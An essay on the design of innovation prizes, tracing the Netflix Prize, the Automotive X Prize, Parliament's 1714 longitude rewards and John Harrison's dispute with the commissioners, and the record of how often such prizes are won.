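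The rules gave entrants no reason to keep their systems simple. If adding 20 more programs lowered a team's RMSE by 0.0001, it made sense to add them, even if they made the system much harder to run. Netflix could have limited the number of programs or the computing time, but in 2006 it would have had to guess a reasonable limit, and a strict one might have discouraged the experiments that showed which methods worked.

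If Netflix had offered only the $50,000 it paid for the 2007 system, that system might not have existed. Many of the teams that made such rapid progress in the first year were presumably hoping to win the $1 million.

The money was probably still well spent. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that personalisation and recommendations save Netflix more than $1 billion a year, mainly by persuading customers not to cancel. This is the company's own estimate, and it covers far more than the methods from the contest. But if those methods accounted for only 0.1% of one year's savings, they would have paid for the grand prize.

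Much of the useful work came from people who did not win. Simon Funk shared his version of matrix factorisation freely, and the Boltzmann machine came from a group other than the $1 million winners. A funder who judged the contest only by the winning entry would miss this benefit, but funders could not count on it, since Funk had no obligation to share his work.

### How streaming changed the purpose

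Netflix began streaming films in 2007, a few months after the contest started. Customers who ordered DVDs chose them days before watching and could not quickly exchange them, so accurate rating predictions were valuable. With streaming, they could try a film for five minutes and switch to something else.

People may also want different things when they choose in advance. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* suggests that customers ordered serious films they expected to be in the mood for later, but chose something easier when they wanted to watch immediately. Several of its readers reported doing this. A program could correctly predict that a customer would give a long historical drama five stars, yet recommend it on a night when the customer wanted something easier.

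Streaming also gave Netflix better information. A star rating had been the main sign that a DVD customer had watched a film, but with streaming the company could see what people watched, when, and whether they gave up halfway. By 2013 Amatriain described rating prediction as only one of many components of a good recommendation system, along with others such as popularity, novelty and variety. In 2017 Netflix dropped the star ratings that entrants had spent three years learning to predict and began asking customers for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead.

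Netflix could hardly have put all this into the rules in 2006, but it might have kept the right to change the target after each progress prize, or set an end date for the contest. As the rules stood, the grand prize stayed open for at least five years, and Netflix had to pay whoever reached the threshold, however little it still needed the result.

### Why Netflix did not measure the purpose itself

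Netflix can measure fairly directly whether a new recommendation program keeps customers subscribed. It gives the program to a random group of customers for two to six months and compares them with a similar group that still uses the old one. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt call these tests their most important source of information for product decisions.

The results often contradict people's judgement. In one test, Netflix compared two lists of programmes similar to its political drama *House of Cards*. The list that people tended to think more relevant, which included the original British series, did worse than the one that gave more weight to popularity.

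Scores on old data do not reliably predict these results. They rest on the assumption that customers would have watched the same things if Netflix had recommended different ones. This puts a new program that suggests unfamiliar films at a disadvantage, because few customers will have watched films that Netflix had not shown them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt still use such scores to decide which programs to try on customers, but write that the scores predict the results of those trials less well than they would like.

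Netflix could not have run live tests of every team's program. To detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the share of customers who stay, it needs about 2 million customers in each group, if roughly half of them stay. Testing one program from each of the 5,169 teams would have taken more than 10 billion customers, and Netflix had only 65 million even in 2015. It could have used RMSE to choose five or ten finalists and then tested their programs on customers. But teams would have had to submit working software instead of a file of predictions, and the strongest teams might have been less willing to spend three years on a contest whose outcome was so hard to predict.

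### What researchers gained

*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a long review in *Statistical Science*, calls the contest an invaluable contribution to the research community. Before 2006, researchers had much smaller public data sets for comparing recommendation methods. The contest gave them 100 million real ratings and an independent test. Matrix factorisation became a standard tool, and the previously dominant method, looking for customers with similar tastes, became one component among several.

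The main complaint is that the contest encouraged researchers to focus on reducing rating error, while customers care about the few films at the top of their list. Suppose a customer would give one film five stars and another four. Program A predicts 4.4 for the first and 4.5 for the second, for an RMSE of about 0.55. Program B predicts 3.9 and 2.9, for an RMSE of 1.1. Program A has half the error, but it recommends the wrong film first.

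Koren answered this complaint in 2007, arguing on the contest's online forum that even a 1% reduction in RMSE made a significant difference to the ten films a customer would see. This is a good reason not to dismiss the small improvements on the leaderboard, but it does not show that customers would have watched more or stayed longer. Netflix's later experience with live tests suggests that the connection between accuracy and those outcomes was weak.

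It is harder to say how much the contest distorted the field, because nobody has measured what recommendation researchers would have worked on without it. Rating prediction was already a common research problem in 2006, partly because ratings were easy to collect and score, but a free data set and a $1 million prize must have made it more attractive. Researchers also gained methods that worked on other problems. Matrix factorisation, for example, can use records of what people watched or bought as well as their star ratings.

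### The customers in the data

Netflix had removed customers' names from the data and altered some of the ratings and dates. In 2007 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, showed that this did not make the customers anonymous. They compared the data with ratings that people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database under their own names or usernames.

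The method works because few people rate the same combination of films at around the same time. Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, were enough to single out 99% of the customers in the data if the dates were accurate to within two weeks. Someone who had publicly reviewed eight films might reveal every film they had rated privately on Netflix, including ones that hinted at their politics or sexuality.

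When the first contest ended, Netflix announced another. Entrants would get customers' ages, genders, postal codes and past choices, and would have to predict which films those customers would like. Netflix would pay $500,000 to the leading team after six months and another $500,000 to the leader after eighteen, with no threshold to reach. This design was better in some respects, because the task was closer to what Netflix needed and the company would not have had to wait years for the last fraction of a percentage point.

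But age, gender and postal code together can identify a person even more easily than a list of films. Four customers sued Netflix in December 2009 over the original data release, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, raised privacy concerns. Netflix cancelled the new contest in March 2010 and settled the lawsuit a week later.

The public data made the first contest cheap to enter and easy to judge, but it also put at risk the privacy of customers who had not entered. RMSE did not measure privacy, and entrants could not protect it because Netflix had published the data before they began work.

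### Letting the winner keep the patent

Netflix required only a non-exclusive licence from the winner, who could still sell the system to others. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) defends such arrangements, arguing that the cash rewards the qualities the rules can measure and the patent rewards the others.

In a simplified example, a company can give a new car excellent fuel economy for $8 million and make it comfortable for $4 million. Fuel economy is worth $20 million to society, and comfort is worth $15 million. With a patent, the company can collect 30% of that value through sales. A funder offers $10 million for fuel economy, which it can measure, but does not know how to define comfort in the rules.

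| Arrangement | Company's return on fuel economy (cost $8 million) | Company's return on comfort (cost $4 million) | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent only | $6 million | $4.5 million | Comfort |
| Prize only, with the design free for anyone to copy | $10 million | $0 | Fuel economy |
| Prize and patent | $16 million | $4.5 million | Both |

Only the prize and the patent together cover the cost of both qualities. The funder could also save money, since any prize above $2 million would now make fuel economy worthwhile.

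Galasso and colleagues also find that patent races tend to reward speed over quality, and that a prize can correct this. An inventor who fears that a rival will file first may patent a mediocre design, but she cannot collect a prize until the design meets the funder's standard.

The argument assumes that buyers can recognise the missing quality and will pay for it, and that the inventor can reach those buyers and keep enough of what they pay. In the example, if the company could collect only 20% of the value of comfort, its return would be $3 million and it would leave comfort out despite the patent. The benefit of the better product must also outweigh the harm from the patent holder's higher prices. Challenge Works presents the combination as better than either a patent or a prize alone, but the paper's abstract calls it only "often preferable". The paper's conclusions come from a theoretical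 model, not from a comparison of actual contests.

The assumptions did not fit the Netflix Prize well. The missing qualities were low running costs and ease of updating. Netflix was the obvious customer for a simpler system, but it was already entitled to a licence and had no need to pay extra. Other companies might have paid for one. But in the last month of the contest, with The Ensemble catching up, a team that stopped to simplify its system could have lost the $1 million prize.

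Keeping the patent also doesn't help when the missing quality benefits someone other than the buyer. A company choosing recommendation software might pay for accuracy and speed but not for its customers' privacy. The patent doesn't help either when the buyer cannot judge the quality, as with a medical test whose rare errors are discovered only years later, or when there is no market, because the patent is then worth nothing.

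Where there is a market, a funder can instead tie the prize to sales, as the electricity companies did with their refrigerator. Challenge Works summarises a model by Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2012) in which such a prize works better than a patent as long as inventors can't inflate the sales figures. If they can, for example by buying their own products, the prize loses its value as an incentive.

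### The Automotive X Prize

The car example resembles a real contest, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which the X Prize Foundation launched in 2008. It offered $10 million for vehicles that could travel at least 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. This measure, called miles per gallon equivalent (MPGe), lets people compare petrol and electric cars. Vehicles also had to emit less than 200 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, including emissions from producing the fuel, and be suitable for mass production.

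MIT News gives the economic argument for such a prize. Drivers do not pay the full cost of the carbon dioxide they emit, so manufacturers have too little reason to develop efficient cars. Drivers do pay for comfort and appearance, so in theory this is close to the ideal case for combining a prize with a patent.

The contest attracted 136 vehicles from 111 teams, according to Xconomy's *We Can Get There From Here*, and the judges tested them on a racetrack in Michigan. In September 2010 the foundation divided the $10 million among three winners. Edison2, a team from Virginia, won $5 million in the mainstream class with the Very Light Car, a four-seater that achieved 102.5 MPGe with an engine that ran mostly on ethanol. Li-ion Motors of North Carolina won $2.5 million for a car with two seats side by side. The Swiss team X-Tracer won $2.5 million for an enclosed electric motorcycle in the class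 for vehicles with one seat behind the other.

Edison2 reached the target mainly by reducing weight and air resistance. Its car weighed less than 450 kg and had its wheels outside the body. Autoblog's *What Did The X-Prize Achieve?* (2010) doubted that buyers would accept such a design. It was harsher about the X-Tracer, saying that it had barely qualified under the rules and took serious training to use.

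None of the three winning vehicles went into mass production. The judges could consider whether a design was suitable for mass production, but they could not make anyone build the factory or buy the car. Developing a car for the mass market costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so for a small team the right to sell its design was worth much less than the model might suggest, and the $5 million prize was a more realistic goal.

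Fuel economy and comfort also conflicted. In the simplified example, a company can pay for one without affecting the other, but in a real car, soundproofing, air conditioning and a larger body all add weight or air resistance. A team that made its car more pleasant to drive risked missing 100 MPGe, so the prize gave it a reason to make the car less comfortable than it would otherwise have been.

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) studied the contest while it was running and found that writing the specifications was much more complicated than economic theory had assumed. The rules of a car prize have to cover different fuels, seating arrangements and safety requirements, and each decision favours some designs over others. For example, the separate class for vehicles with one seat behind the other gave a motorcycle a chance to win.

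Whether the contest failed depends on which aim it is judged by. The foundation had spoken of breaking America's addiction to oil, and three prototypes did nothing towards that. XPRIZE's *Deep Tech + Exploration*, an account of its past contests, gives the more modest aim of proving that super-efficient, production-ready cars were possible. The winners proved that a car could reach 100 MPGe, although calling their cars "production-ready" is generous.

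In December 2010, three months after the awards, Nissan delivered its first Leaf, a five-seat electric family car officially rated at 99 MPGe. Nissan had not entered the contest and had unveiled the car in 2009, before the track tests began. The Leaf would have narrowly missed the target, but it served the prize's purpose far better than any of the winners because people could buy it.

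## Who decides that the terms are met: the longitude rewards of 1714

A funder that fears paying for the wrong thing can ask its judges to decide more than whether an entry meets a numerical target. The British Parliament did so in 1714, when it offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. It specified how accurate the method had to be, but also required it to be practicable and left a group of commissioners to decide what that meant. In 1764 a watch by the clockmaker John Harrison met the highest standard of accuracy. He and the commissioners then argued for nine years over whether he had earned the money, which was more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Book spotlight* (2025).

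### Finding longitude from the time

Longitude is position east or west of a reference line, such as the one through Greenwich. Sailors could find their latitude, or position north or south, from the height of the Sun at noon. Longitude was harder because the Earth turns, so ships on the same latitude see the same sky at different times. To find their longitude, sailors had to know the difference between the time at their ship and the time at the reference line.

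The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or 15 degrees an hour. Suppose the Sun is at its highest above a ship when it is 4 pm in Greenwich. The ship is four hours behind Greenwich, so its longitude is

4 × 15 = 60 degrees west.

The difficulty was knowing the time in Greenwich. One method was to carry a clock set to Greenwich time. A degree of longitude corresponds to four minutes of time, so a clock that is two minutes wrong puts the ship half a degree out, which is 30 nautical miles at the equator. To stay within that limit for six weeks, a clock could drift by no more than about three seconds a day. The best pendulum clocks could do this on land, but a pendulum does not keep time on a rolling ship.

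The other method, lunar distances, used the Moon as the clock. The Moon moves against the stars by slightly more than half a degree an hour (de Grijs 2020, *A (not so) brief history of lunar distances*). A navigator could measure its distance from a star and look up when an observer in Greenwich would see the same distance. But the Earth turns about 27 times as fast as the Moon moves against the stars, so an error of one arcminute, about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width, became an error of nearly half a degree in longitude. In 1714 astronomers could not predict the Moon's position to within an arcminute, and sailors had no instrument that could measure it that precisely from a moving deck.

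### What the Act said

Both ideas were old. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 1*, several methods were already "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice". Parliament therefore offered money for results and left the method open.

| Accuracy of the method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Within one degree (60 nautical miles) | £10,000 |
| Within two-thirds of a degree (40 nautical miles) | £15,000 |
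| Within half a degree (30 nautical miles) | £20,000 |

The Act named more than twenty commissioners, among them admirals, politicians, professors of mathematics and the Astronomer Royal, who ran the observatory at Greenwich. Baker (2014), in *Finding latitude in longitude*, sets out what they could pay for. Half of a reward was due once they agreed that a method kept ships safe within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. If five or more commissioners thought a proposal promising, they could spend up to £2,000 in total on trials. The commissioners could also give a smaller sum for a method that met none of the three standards but was still "of considerable Use to the Publick".

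The distances and the voyage left fairly little to argue about. But a majority of the commissioners also had to find the method "practicable", and the Act did not define the word. A clock might count as practicable if its maker's son could use it on one ship, or only if an ordinary captain could buy and use one. "Discover" was almost as vague. Howes points out in Works in Progress that it could mean either to find something out or to reveal it, so an inventor who kept his method secret had arguably not discovered the longitude.

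An earlier reward had been clearer on this point. Thomas Axe, a parish clerk in Devon who died in 1691, left £1,000 for a method of finding longitude to within half a degree that sailors "of mean capacity" could use. The claimant had to produce sworn statements from at least twenty ships' masters who had tried the method on long voyages, and then satisfy two professors of geometry and most of England's senior judges. Nobody collected the money. According to *European Longitude Prizes. IV. Thomas Axe's Impossible Terms* (de Grijs, 2021), Parliament probably took its standard of accuracy and its sea trial partly from Axe's will. But it replaced the twenty masters' statements with a single voyage, which made the reward possible to win and removed the part of the test that would have shown whether ordinary sailors could use the method.

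### Grants to a clockmaker

Parliament gave the commissioners no office, staff or procedure, and as far as anyone knows they did not meet as a group until 1737. Inventors wrote to the Astronomer Royal or the Admiralty, or published pamphlets. Howes writes that the commissioners, acting individually, rejected more than a hundred poor proposals in those 23 years.

Harrison gave the commissioners a reason to meet. He came from a carpenter's family, had little schooling, and built his first clock out of wood at 20. By 1735 he had finished a sea clock, now called H1, which used springs and balances instead of a pendulum. On a trial voyage to Lisbon and back in 1736, it kept time well enough for him to correct a mistake about the ship's position. Harrison could have asked for a voyage to the West Indies, but he thought he could build a better clock and asked for money to do so. The commissioners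 promised him £500, half of it in advance.

The commissioners, who came to be known as the Board of Longitude, went on paying Harrison for more than twenty years. *The Longitude Reward* (Wise, 2015) lists seven payments between 1737 and 1760, totalling £3,250, enough to employ about four skilled tradesmen throughout. Harrison's second clock never went to sea, and he worked on the third for some seventeen years without being satisfied with it. In 1759 he produced a very different device, a watch 13 cm across, now called H4. *The Early Commissioners in Transition* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), a chapter in a new Cambridge history of the Board, describes relations in the first two decades as cordial and supportive.

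These payments were push funding. With only the promise of a reward, Harrison would have had to raise the £3,250 himself. By the early 1750s, a private backer would have been funding a man with three unfinished or abandoned machines and no date for a fourth.

### Two voyages and a new Act

Harrison was 68 when the commissioners sent H4 to Jamaica, so his son William took it. In January 1762, after two months at sea, it was 5.1 seconds slow. Four seconds of time correspond to one arcminute of longitude, so the error was about one and a quarter nautical miles, well within the 30 allowed for the full reward.

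The commissioners did not pay the reward. A watch that runs fast in the heat and slow in the cold can still show the right time on arrival if its errors cancel out. They also had no reliable figure for the longitude of Jamaica, so they could not be sure how well the watch had done. In August 1762 they decided that the watch, H4, was useful but not yet proven. They gave Harrison £1,500 and promised £1,000 more after a second trial.

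For that trial they sent an astronomer, Nevil Maskelyne, to Barbados to establish the island's longitude. William Harrison arrived in May 1764 after 47 days at sea. The watch was 39.2 seconds out, equivalent to an error of just under ten nautical miles. Everyone now agreed that it had kept time within the limit for the £20,000 reward, according to Oxford University Press (2017).

The second voyage made it unlikely that the watch had succeeded by luck. If a mediocre watch had a one-in-five chance of passing one voyage because its errors cancelled, it would have only a one-in-25 chance of passing two. But both voyages tested the same watch, so they couldn't show whether anyone could make another.

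In 1763 Parliament had asked Harrison to explain the watch to eleven witnesses so that other makers could copy it. He feared that this would cost him the full reward, so he did not do it. In 1765 Parliament passed an Act accepting that H4 had kept the ship's position to within ten miles, but changing how the £20,000 would be paid. Harrison would get the first half, less the £2,500 he had received since the Jamaica voyage, for explaining how the watch worked and handing over all four timekeepers. To get the second half, he would have to show that others of the same kind could be made and would work as well.

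That August Harrison took H4 apart in front of six experts, including three watchmakers, and spent a week answering their questions. They certified that he had explained everything, and the commissioners paid. They then hired one of the six, Larcum Kendall, to make a copy. Kendall delivered it in January 1770, and a panel judged it identical to the original. But the commissioners still wanted two more watches from Harrison himself, who was now 76. He made one and appealed to George III, who had it tested at his private observatory and took Harrison's side. In 1773 Parliament voted Harrison £8,750.

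| Date | Paid to Harrison | For |
|---|---|---|
| 1737–1760 | £3,250 | Developing the four timekeepers |
| 1762 | £1,500 | A useful but unproven invention |
| 1764 | £1,000 | The second voyage |
| 1765 | £7,500 | Explaining H4 and handing over the timekeepers |
| 1773 | £8,750 | A further reward, voted by Parliament |

The payments to John Harrison come to £22,000, more than the largest reward in the Act, although the commissioners never declared that he had won that reward.

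### Did the rules change?

Harrison had no doubt that he had met the terms. In 1765 he published an 18-page protest addressed to the commissioners, which History News Network's *Prize part of longitude's history on sale* describes as indignant. He had good grounds, because the 1714 Act required one voyage to the West Indies and H4 had made two. The Act did not require him to give up his machines, teach his competitors or build copies. By the time Parliament added these conditions, he had spent more than thirty years on sea clocks and had no other buyer on similar terms.

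Changing the rules for one entrant can also put off others. Suppose an inventor would have to spend £1,500 for a 10% chance of meeting the terms of a £20,000 reward. If she is sure the judges will pay, that chance is worth £2,000 to her, and she can justify the expense. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that they will find a reason not to pay even if she meets the terms, it is worth only £1,000 and she stays out.

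The commissioners believed they were applying a condition that had been in the Act from the start. The Act promised a reward for a practicable method but tested it with a single voyage, so they had to decide what to do with an entry that passed the test but did not clearly meet the wider requirement. In 1765 none of them doubted that H4 had found the longitude, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, but they were unsure whether anyone could build another timekeeper that would do the same. Contemporaries saw Harrison as an intuitive mechanic with a natural genius, and *James Short and John Harrison*, an article from London's Science Museum, notes that this made it urgent to capture his skill and pass it on. Harrison was in his seventies, and if he had taken the £20,000 and died without explaining his work, the public would have had a timekeeper for only one ship.

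Even a watch that others could copy might be too expensive to be much use. Kendall's copy cost about £500. At that price, equipping 300 ships would have cost £150,000, nearly as much as the Board of Longitude spent in its existence.

Parliament had recently shown that judges can also be too easy to satisfy. In 1739 it agreed to pay Joanna Stephens £5,000 for her bladder stone cure if she revealed the recipe and the cure passed a trial. The recipe included burnt snails, herbs and a lot of soap. After year-long trials on four patients, the trustees were satisfied, with two of the 28 dissenting, and Stephens was paid in 1740. Parliament had kept to its terms, but doctors and chemists were soon arguing about whether she had discovered anything. The longitude commissioners had reason to fear a similar embarrassment over a reward four times as large.

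The commissioners were right about what the navy needed, and requiring a second watch was a fair reading of "practicable". But they had been paying for Harrison's work since 1737, and could have told him at any time before the first voyage how many copies they would want and who should make them. Their insistence on two more watches from Harrison after 1770 is harder to defend. The question was whether other people could make the watch, and Kendall's copy was better evidence of that than anything Harrison could have built.

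*The Birth of the Board of Longitude*, another chapter of the Cambridge history, by Baker and colleagues, describes how the commissioners used legislation to force a settlement while the Harrisons lobbied and published. The two sides were in effect negotiating a contract after the work was complete. The commissioners had the stronger position because they held the money, at least until the king became involved.

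### A judge who preferred the other method

Harrison's supporters have blamed much of this on Maskelyne, who had his own reasons to doubt the watch. He had used lunar distances to find his longitude on a voyage to St Helena in 1761, and had published a guide to the method. In Barbados, William Harrison objected that Maskelyne, who was there to judge the second trial, was a rival for the reward. On 8 February 1765 Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, which made him a commissioner. The next day he sent the other commissioners a memorandum arguing that lunar distances could find the longitude to within a degree.

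Maskelyne also took charge of H4 after Harrison surrendered it, tested it at Greenwich for ten months, and reported that it could not "be depended upon". Wise, who sides firmly with Harrison, believes that Maskelyne wanted the watch to fail.

Historians now tend to defend Maskelyne. Royal Museums Greenwich (2011) calls most of the accusations against him and his colleagues "almost certainly untrue". Howes presents him as an energetic scientist who wanted more data on the watch and knew from experience that a cheaper method worked. Harrison and some other contemporaries suspected him of seeking money, but he made a point of recording that he never profited from his extra work on lunar tables, according to Royal Museums Greenwich (2012).

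Maskelyne joined the commissioners after they had refused the full reward in 1762 and after Parliament had first asked for disclosure in 1763. He therefore cannot have been the source of their doubt, though he may have helped to prolong it. The Barbados trial, which he helped to judge, also went in Harrison's favour.

The Greenwich test is a better reason for complaint. Maskelyne may have run it honestly, but he had publicly committed himself to the competing method, and Harrison had little means of checking the report from Maskelyne's observatory. Harrison's supporters would have found the verdict harder to dismiss if the commissioners had asked someone with no preference to supervise the test, or had let Harrison send an observer. According to Cambridge University Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, many of the Board's minutes from 1765 onwards were based on Maskelyne's own notes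 or summaries, so historians judging whether he treated Harrison fairly depend partly on what he wrote down.

An entrant's suspicion of the judges can matter even when it is mistaken. Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer who had produced by far the best tables of the Moon's motion, hesitated to submit them because he did not believe the British would give the reward to a foreigner.

### Mayer's heirs and Euler

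Mayer eventually sent his tables, and James Bradley, then Astronomer Royal, compared them with more than 230 observations made at Greenwich. He found no error larger than about one and a half arcminutes, which he judged would put a ship's longitude out by only a little more than half a degree. By then sailors could also make the measurement, because instrument makers had developed reflecting quadrants and sextants that worked on a moving deck.

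Mayer died in 1762. In 1765 the commissioners resolved to ask Parliament for up to £5,000 for his widow, and she received £3,000. Leonhard Euler, the Swiss mathematician whose equations Mayer had used, received £300.

These were small sums for a method that Maskelyne said was accurate to within a degree, the standard for £10,000. Several experienced mariners supported him with their own journals, but they said that an observation and its calculations could take up to four hours, and that the method was useless when cloud hid the Moon. Like H4, lunar distances had met one of the Act's standards of accuracy, but not every ship could use them. The commissioners were unwilling to pay the full amount for either the astronomers' method or the clockmaker's, which counts against the idea that they were simply protecting their friends. Mayer's heirs received a much smaller share of the sum his accuracy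 might have earned than Harrison did of his.

The commissioners then paid to make the calculations shorter. They funded an annual *Nautical Almanac*, first published for 1767 under Maskelyne's direction, which listed the Moon's distance from the Sun and various stars every three hours. They gave George Witchell £100 to compute and print tables of corrections, and Israel Lyons £50 for a quicker way of working them out. James Cook used the Almanac on his first Pacific voyage, which left in 1768, when H4 was still the only watch of its kind and too precious to send.

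### Whether the reward redirected anyone

Howes argues that the £20,000 reward was ineffectual and that the Act's real achievement was to pay for trials and experiments. His best example is Mayer, who was born nine years after Parliament announced the reward. According to de Grijs, Mayer improved his lunar tables because he needed better longitudes for his maps. Friends had to urge him to send the tables to Britain. The reward may have helped bring them to London, but it did not cause Mayer to make them.

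It is less certain that the reward redirected Harrison's work. He had been building clocks for more than a decade before he approached the commissioners, and nobody knows exactly why he turned to marine clocks. But a marine clock is a different machine from a land clock, and a craftsman who lived far from London had no obvious customers for one. A reward of several hundred years' wages is a plausible reason for the change. If so, it redirected his work for the rest of his working life, though the grants kept him going.

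Howes also makes too much of the 23-year wait before the first meeting. Baker explains that the commissioners had no procedure for meeting, and that some of them did not think they ought to consider every proposal. Inventors had long taken their ideas to the Astronomer Royal and the Royal Society, and continued to do so. The date of the first meeting is therefore a poor guide to when serious work began. Harrison started work on H1 seven years earlier.

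Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude*, find that the Act encouraged considerable activity in the two decades after 1714, but that most of it continued schemes people were already discussing, such as clocks, lunar distances, magnetic compass readings and signals from anchored ships. The reward seems to have increased the amount of work on longitude without changing the ideas behind it much.

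The economists Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, are more positive. They assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers (accurate sea clocks) and argue that the prize drew in key inventors, while the Board's progress payments helped fund their research. An earlier version with the same title, Nicholas (2015), reported that the timing of those payments had no systematic effect on when inventors entered or took out patents. The two findings are compatible, since a grant to Harrison in 1746 could keep him working without persuading another watchmaker to start. But the second finding counts against the idea that the Board could attract people to the subject whenever it spent money.

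Data on chronometer inventors cannot by themselves show how many would have done the work without the reward, but some of the improvement clearly did not depend on one. Shipowners and navies wanted to know where their ships were, so there was a market for reliable timekeepers. Many inventors took out patents, which the Act allowed, and the number of patents rose after Parliament abolished the Board in 1828.

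Burton and Nicholas see the patents as a useful addition to the prize because a patent holder had to describe the invention. Harrison and the commissioners had fought for years over disclosure. The 1765 Act required Harrison to explain his work to other watchmakers before he could be sure of the second £10,000, whereas a patent gives the inventor some protection in return for the explanation.

Several governments, including those of Spain and the Dutch Republic, had offered large longitude rewards before 1714, but none of these rewards had produced a working method. Howes concludes that Britain's differed by also funding development. That probably explains part of Britain's success, but astronomy and instruments had also improved a great deal since the earlier rewards. Charles II had founded the Greenwich observatory in 1675 largely to help with longitude. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer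 Royal, worked there for more than forty years and left a catalogue of 2,935 stars. The lunar-distance method needed such a catalogue, and salaries had paid for most of it, much as grants had paid for the research behind the robots in DARPA's desert race.

### The Board as a funder of research

By the 1760s the commissioners were meeting regularly and had a secretary and a growing list of projects. Over 114 years they spent £157,169. About a third went on publications, mainly the Almanac, another third on expeditions, experiments, instruments and running costs, and the rest on rewards to individuals. A single payment of £20,000 would have been about an eighth of the total. Reviewers of the Cambridge history call the Board Britain's first standing body for funding science and technology, and Howes compares it to DARPA.

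Baker and colleagues show that Parliament never meant the 1714 Act to create a permanent board with regular meetings, only to name people who could judge proposals. The commissioners became an organisation largely because Harrison needed money for longer than anyone expected, and then because they needed proper records to defend their decisions about him. A funder who copied only the £20,000 reward would therefore copy the part of the Act that the commissioners found hardest to use.

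After the dispute with Harrison, Parliament repealed the earlier Acts and in 1774 wrote new terms. It halved the three rewards, to £5,000, £7,500 and £10,000. A clockmaker now had to submit two timekeepers of the same design for long trials at Greenwich before they went to sea, so the question of whether the design could be copied came up at the start. The new terms were much clearer, but they did not end the arguments. *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the watchmaker Thomas Mudge went to Parliament to challenge the Board's judgement of his timekeepers, which weakened the Board's authority. A later dispute between Thomas Earnshaw and the family of John Arnold, over their rival chronometers, was long and bitter but ended with Parliament recognising the Board's authority.

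Nobody won any of the three main rewards under the new terms. With some help from the Board's smaller payments, Arnold, Earnshaw and other makers nevertheless simplified the chronometer until they could produce it in quantity. Prices fell slowly, and many navigators kept using lunar distances well into the nineteenth century. Chronometers were cheap and common enough to replace lunar distances by about 1850, nearly ninety years after H4's voyage to Jamaica.

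## Prizes that expire, are cancelled or are overtaken by events

Parliament could rewrite the terms of the longitude prize in 1774 because it had a standing Board to run the prize and the problem still mattered. Most modern funders announce a target once and then wait, sometimes for ten years or more. In that time, the target can prove too hard for the money on offer, prove too easy because an industry reaches it for its own reasons, or stop mattering, as predicting star ratings did at Netflix.

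A small error in estimating the pace of progress grows into a large one over the life of a contest. Suppose a technology costs $10 million to use today, and a funder offers a ten-year prize for cutting the cost to $1,000. That is a 10,000-fold fall, or a little over 13 halvings. If the cost halves every year without a prize, the industry will reach the target in about 13 years, and the prize might bring the result forward. If it halves every six months, the industry will get there in under seven years, and the funder will pay for a result that would have come anyway. If it halves every two years, the target is almost 27 years away and the contest will probably expire. A funder with only a few years of past prices may be unable to tell which rate is closest to the truth.

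### How often somebody wins

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposes 18 prizes for socially useful AI and, in support, lists the outcomes of 18 earlier prizes. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, compiled another list after spending 10 to 12 hours looking for prizes with a well-specified goal. The table counts each of the Millennium Prize Problems separately, but counts a group of early aviation prizes from the *Daily Mail* newspaper as one.

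| List | Awarded | Partly awarded | Closed without a winner | Ongoing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuéllar and colleagues | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Impacts | 7 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that inducement prizes have high success rates. Of the 15 contests on their list that had finished, 12 (80%) had a winner, and the median winner took three years. But 15 of their 18 prizes came from the X Prize Foundation, now XPRIZE. The other three are the Netflix Prize, DARPA's races and the whole of Kaggle, a website that hosts hundreds of data-science contests. Without those three well-known successes, the success rate is nine out of 12, or 75%.

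Whether a prize was awarded is also a weak measure of its success. The list counts the Automotive X Prize as a success, although none of the winning vehicles went into mass production. It also counts an AI prize sponsored by IBM, which went to the best of three finalists, and a contest like that nearly always has a winner. The partial award was for a hand-held medical device that could diagnose a range of conditions. No team met all the requirements, so in 2017 XPRIZE gave the two best teams $3.6 million of a $10 million purse.

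The other list has the opposite weakness. AI Impacts found no prize that had expired or been withdrawn, although XPRIZE had already closed two without a winner. It also counts the longitude reward as awarded to Harrison, although the commissioners never quite awarded it to him. AI Impacts describes its work as incomplete, and a few hours of searching will mostly turn up prizes that people remember, such as the one Lindbergh won, rather than obscure ones such as Thomas Axe's £1,000 prize. A prize with no deadline also never counts as a failure, because it can stay "ongoing" for ever.

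So a funder cannot use either list to estimate the odds that a new prize will be won. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, warns that historical case studies of prizes are often misleading too. The cases below are more useful for showing how a prize's target can go wrong than how often it does.

### The Google Lunar X Prize

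In September 2007 XPRIZE and Google offered $30 million for privately funded landings on the Moon. The first team to land a robot, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video would win $20 million, and the rest was for second place and bonuses. As in the Ansari contest, at least 90% of a team's money had to come from private sources. The first prize was due to fall to $15 million after 2012.

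About 30 teams registered, but none was ready in time. The sponsors extended the deadline several times and added more than $5 million in milestone payments for teams that tested their landing, driving and camera systems on Earth. In January 2018 XPRIZE announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch by the final deadline of 31 March, and the main prize expired. XPRIZE blamed fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties.

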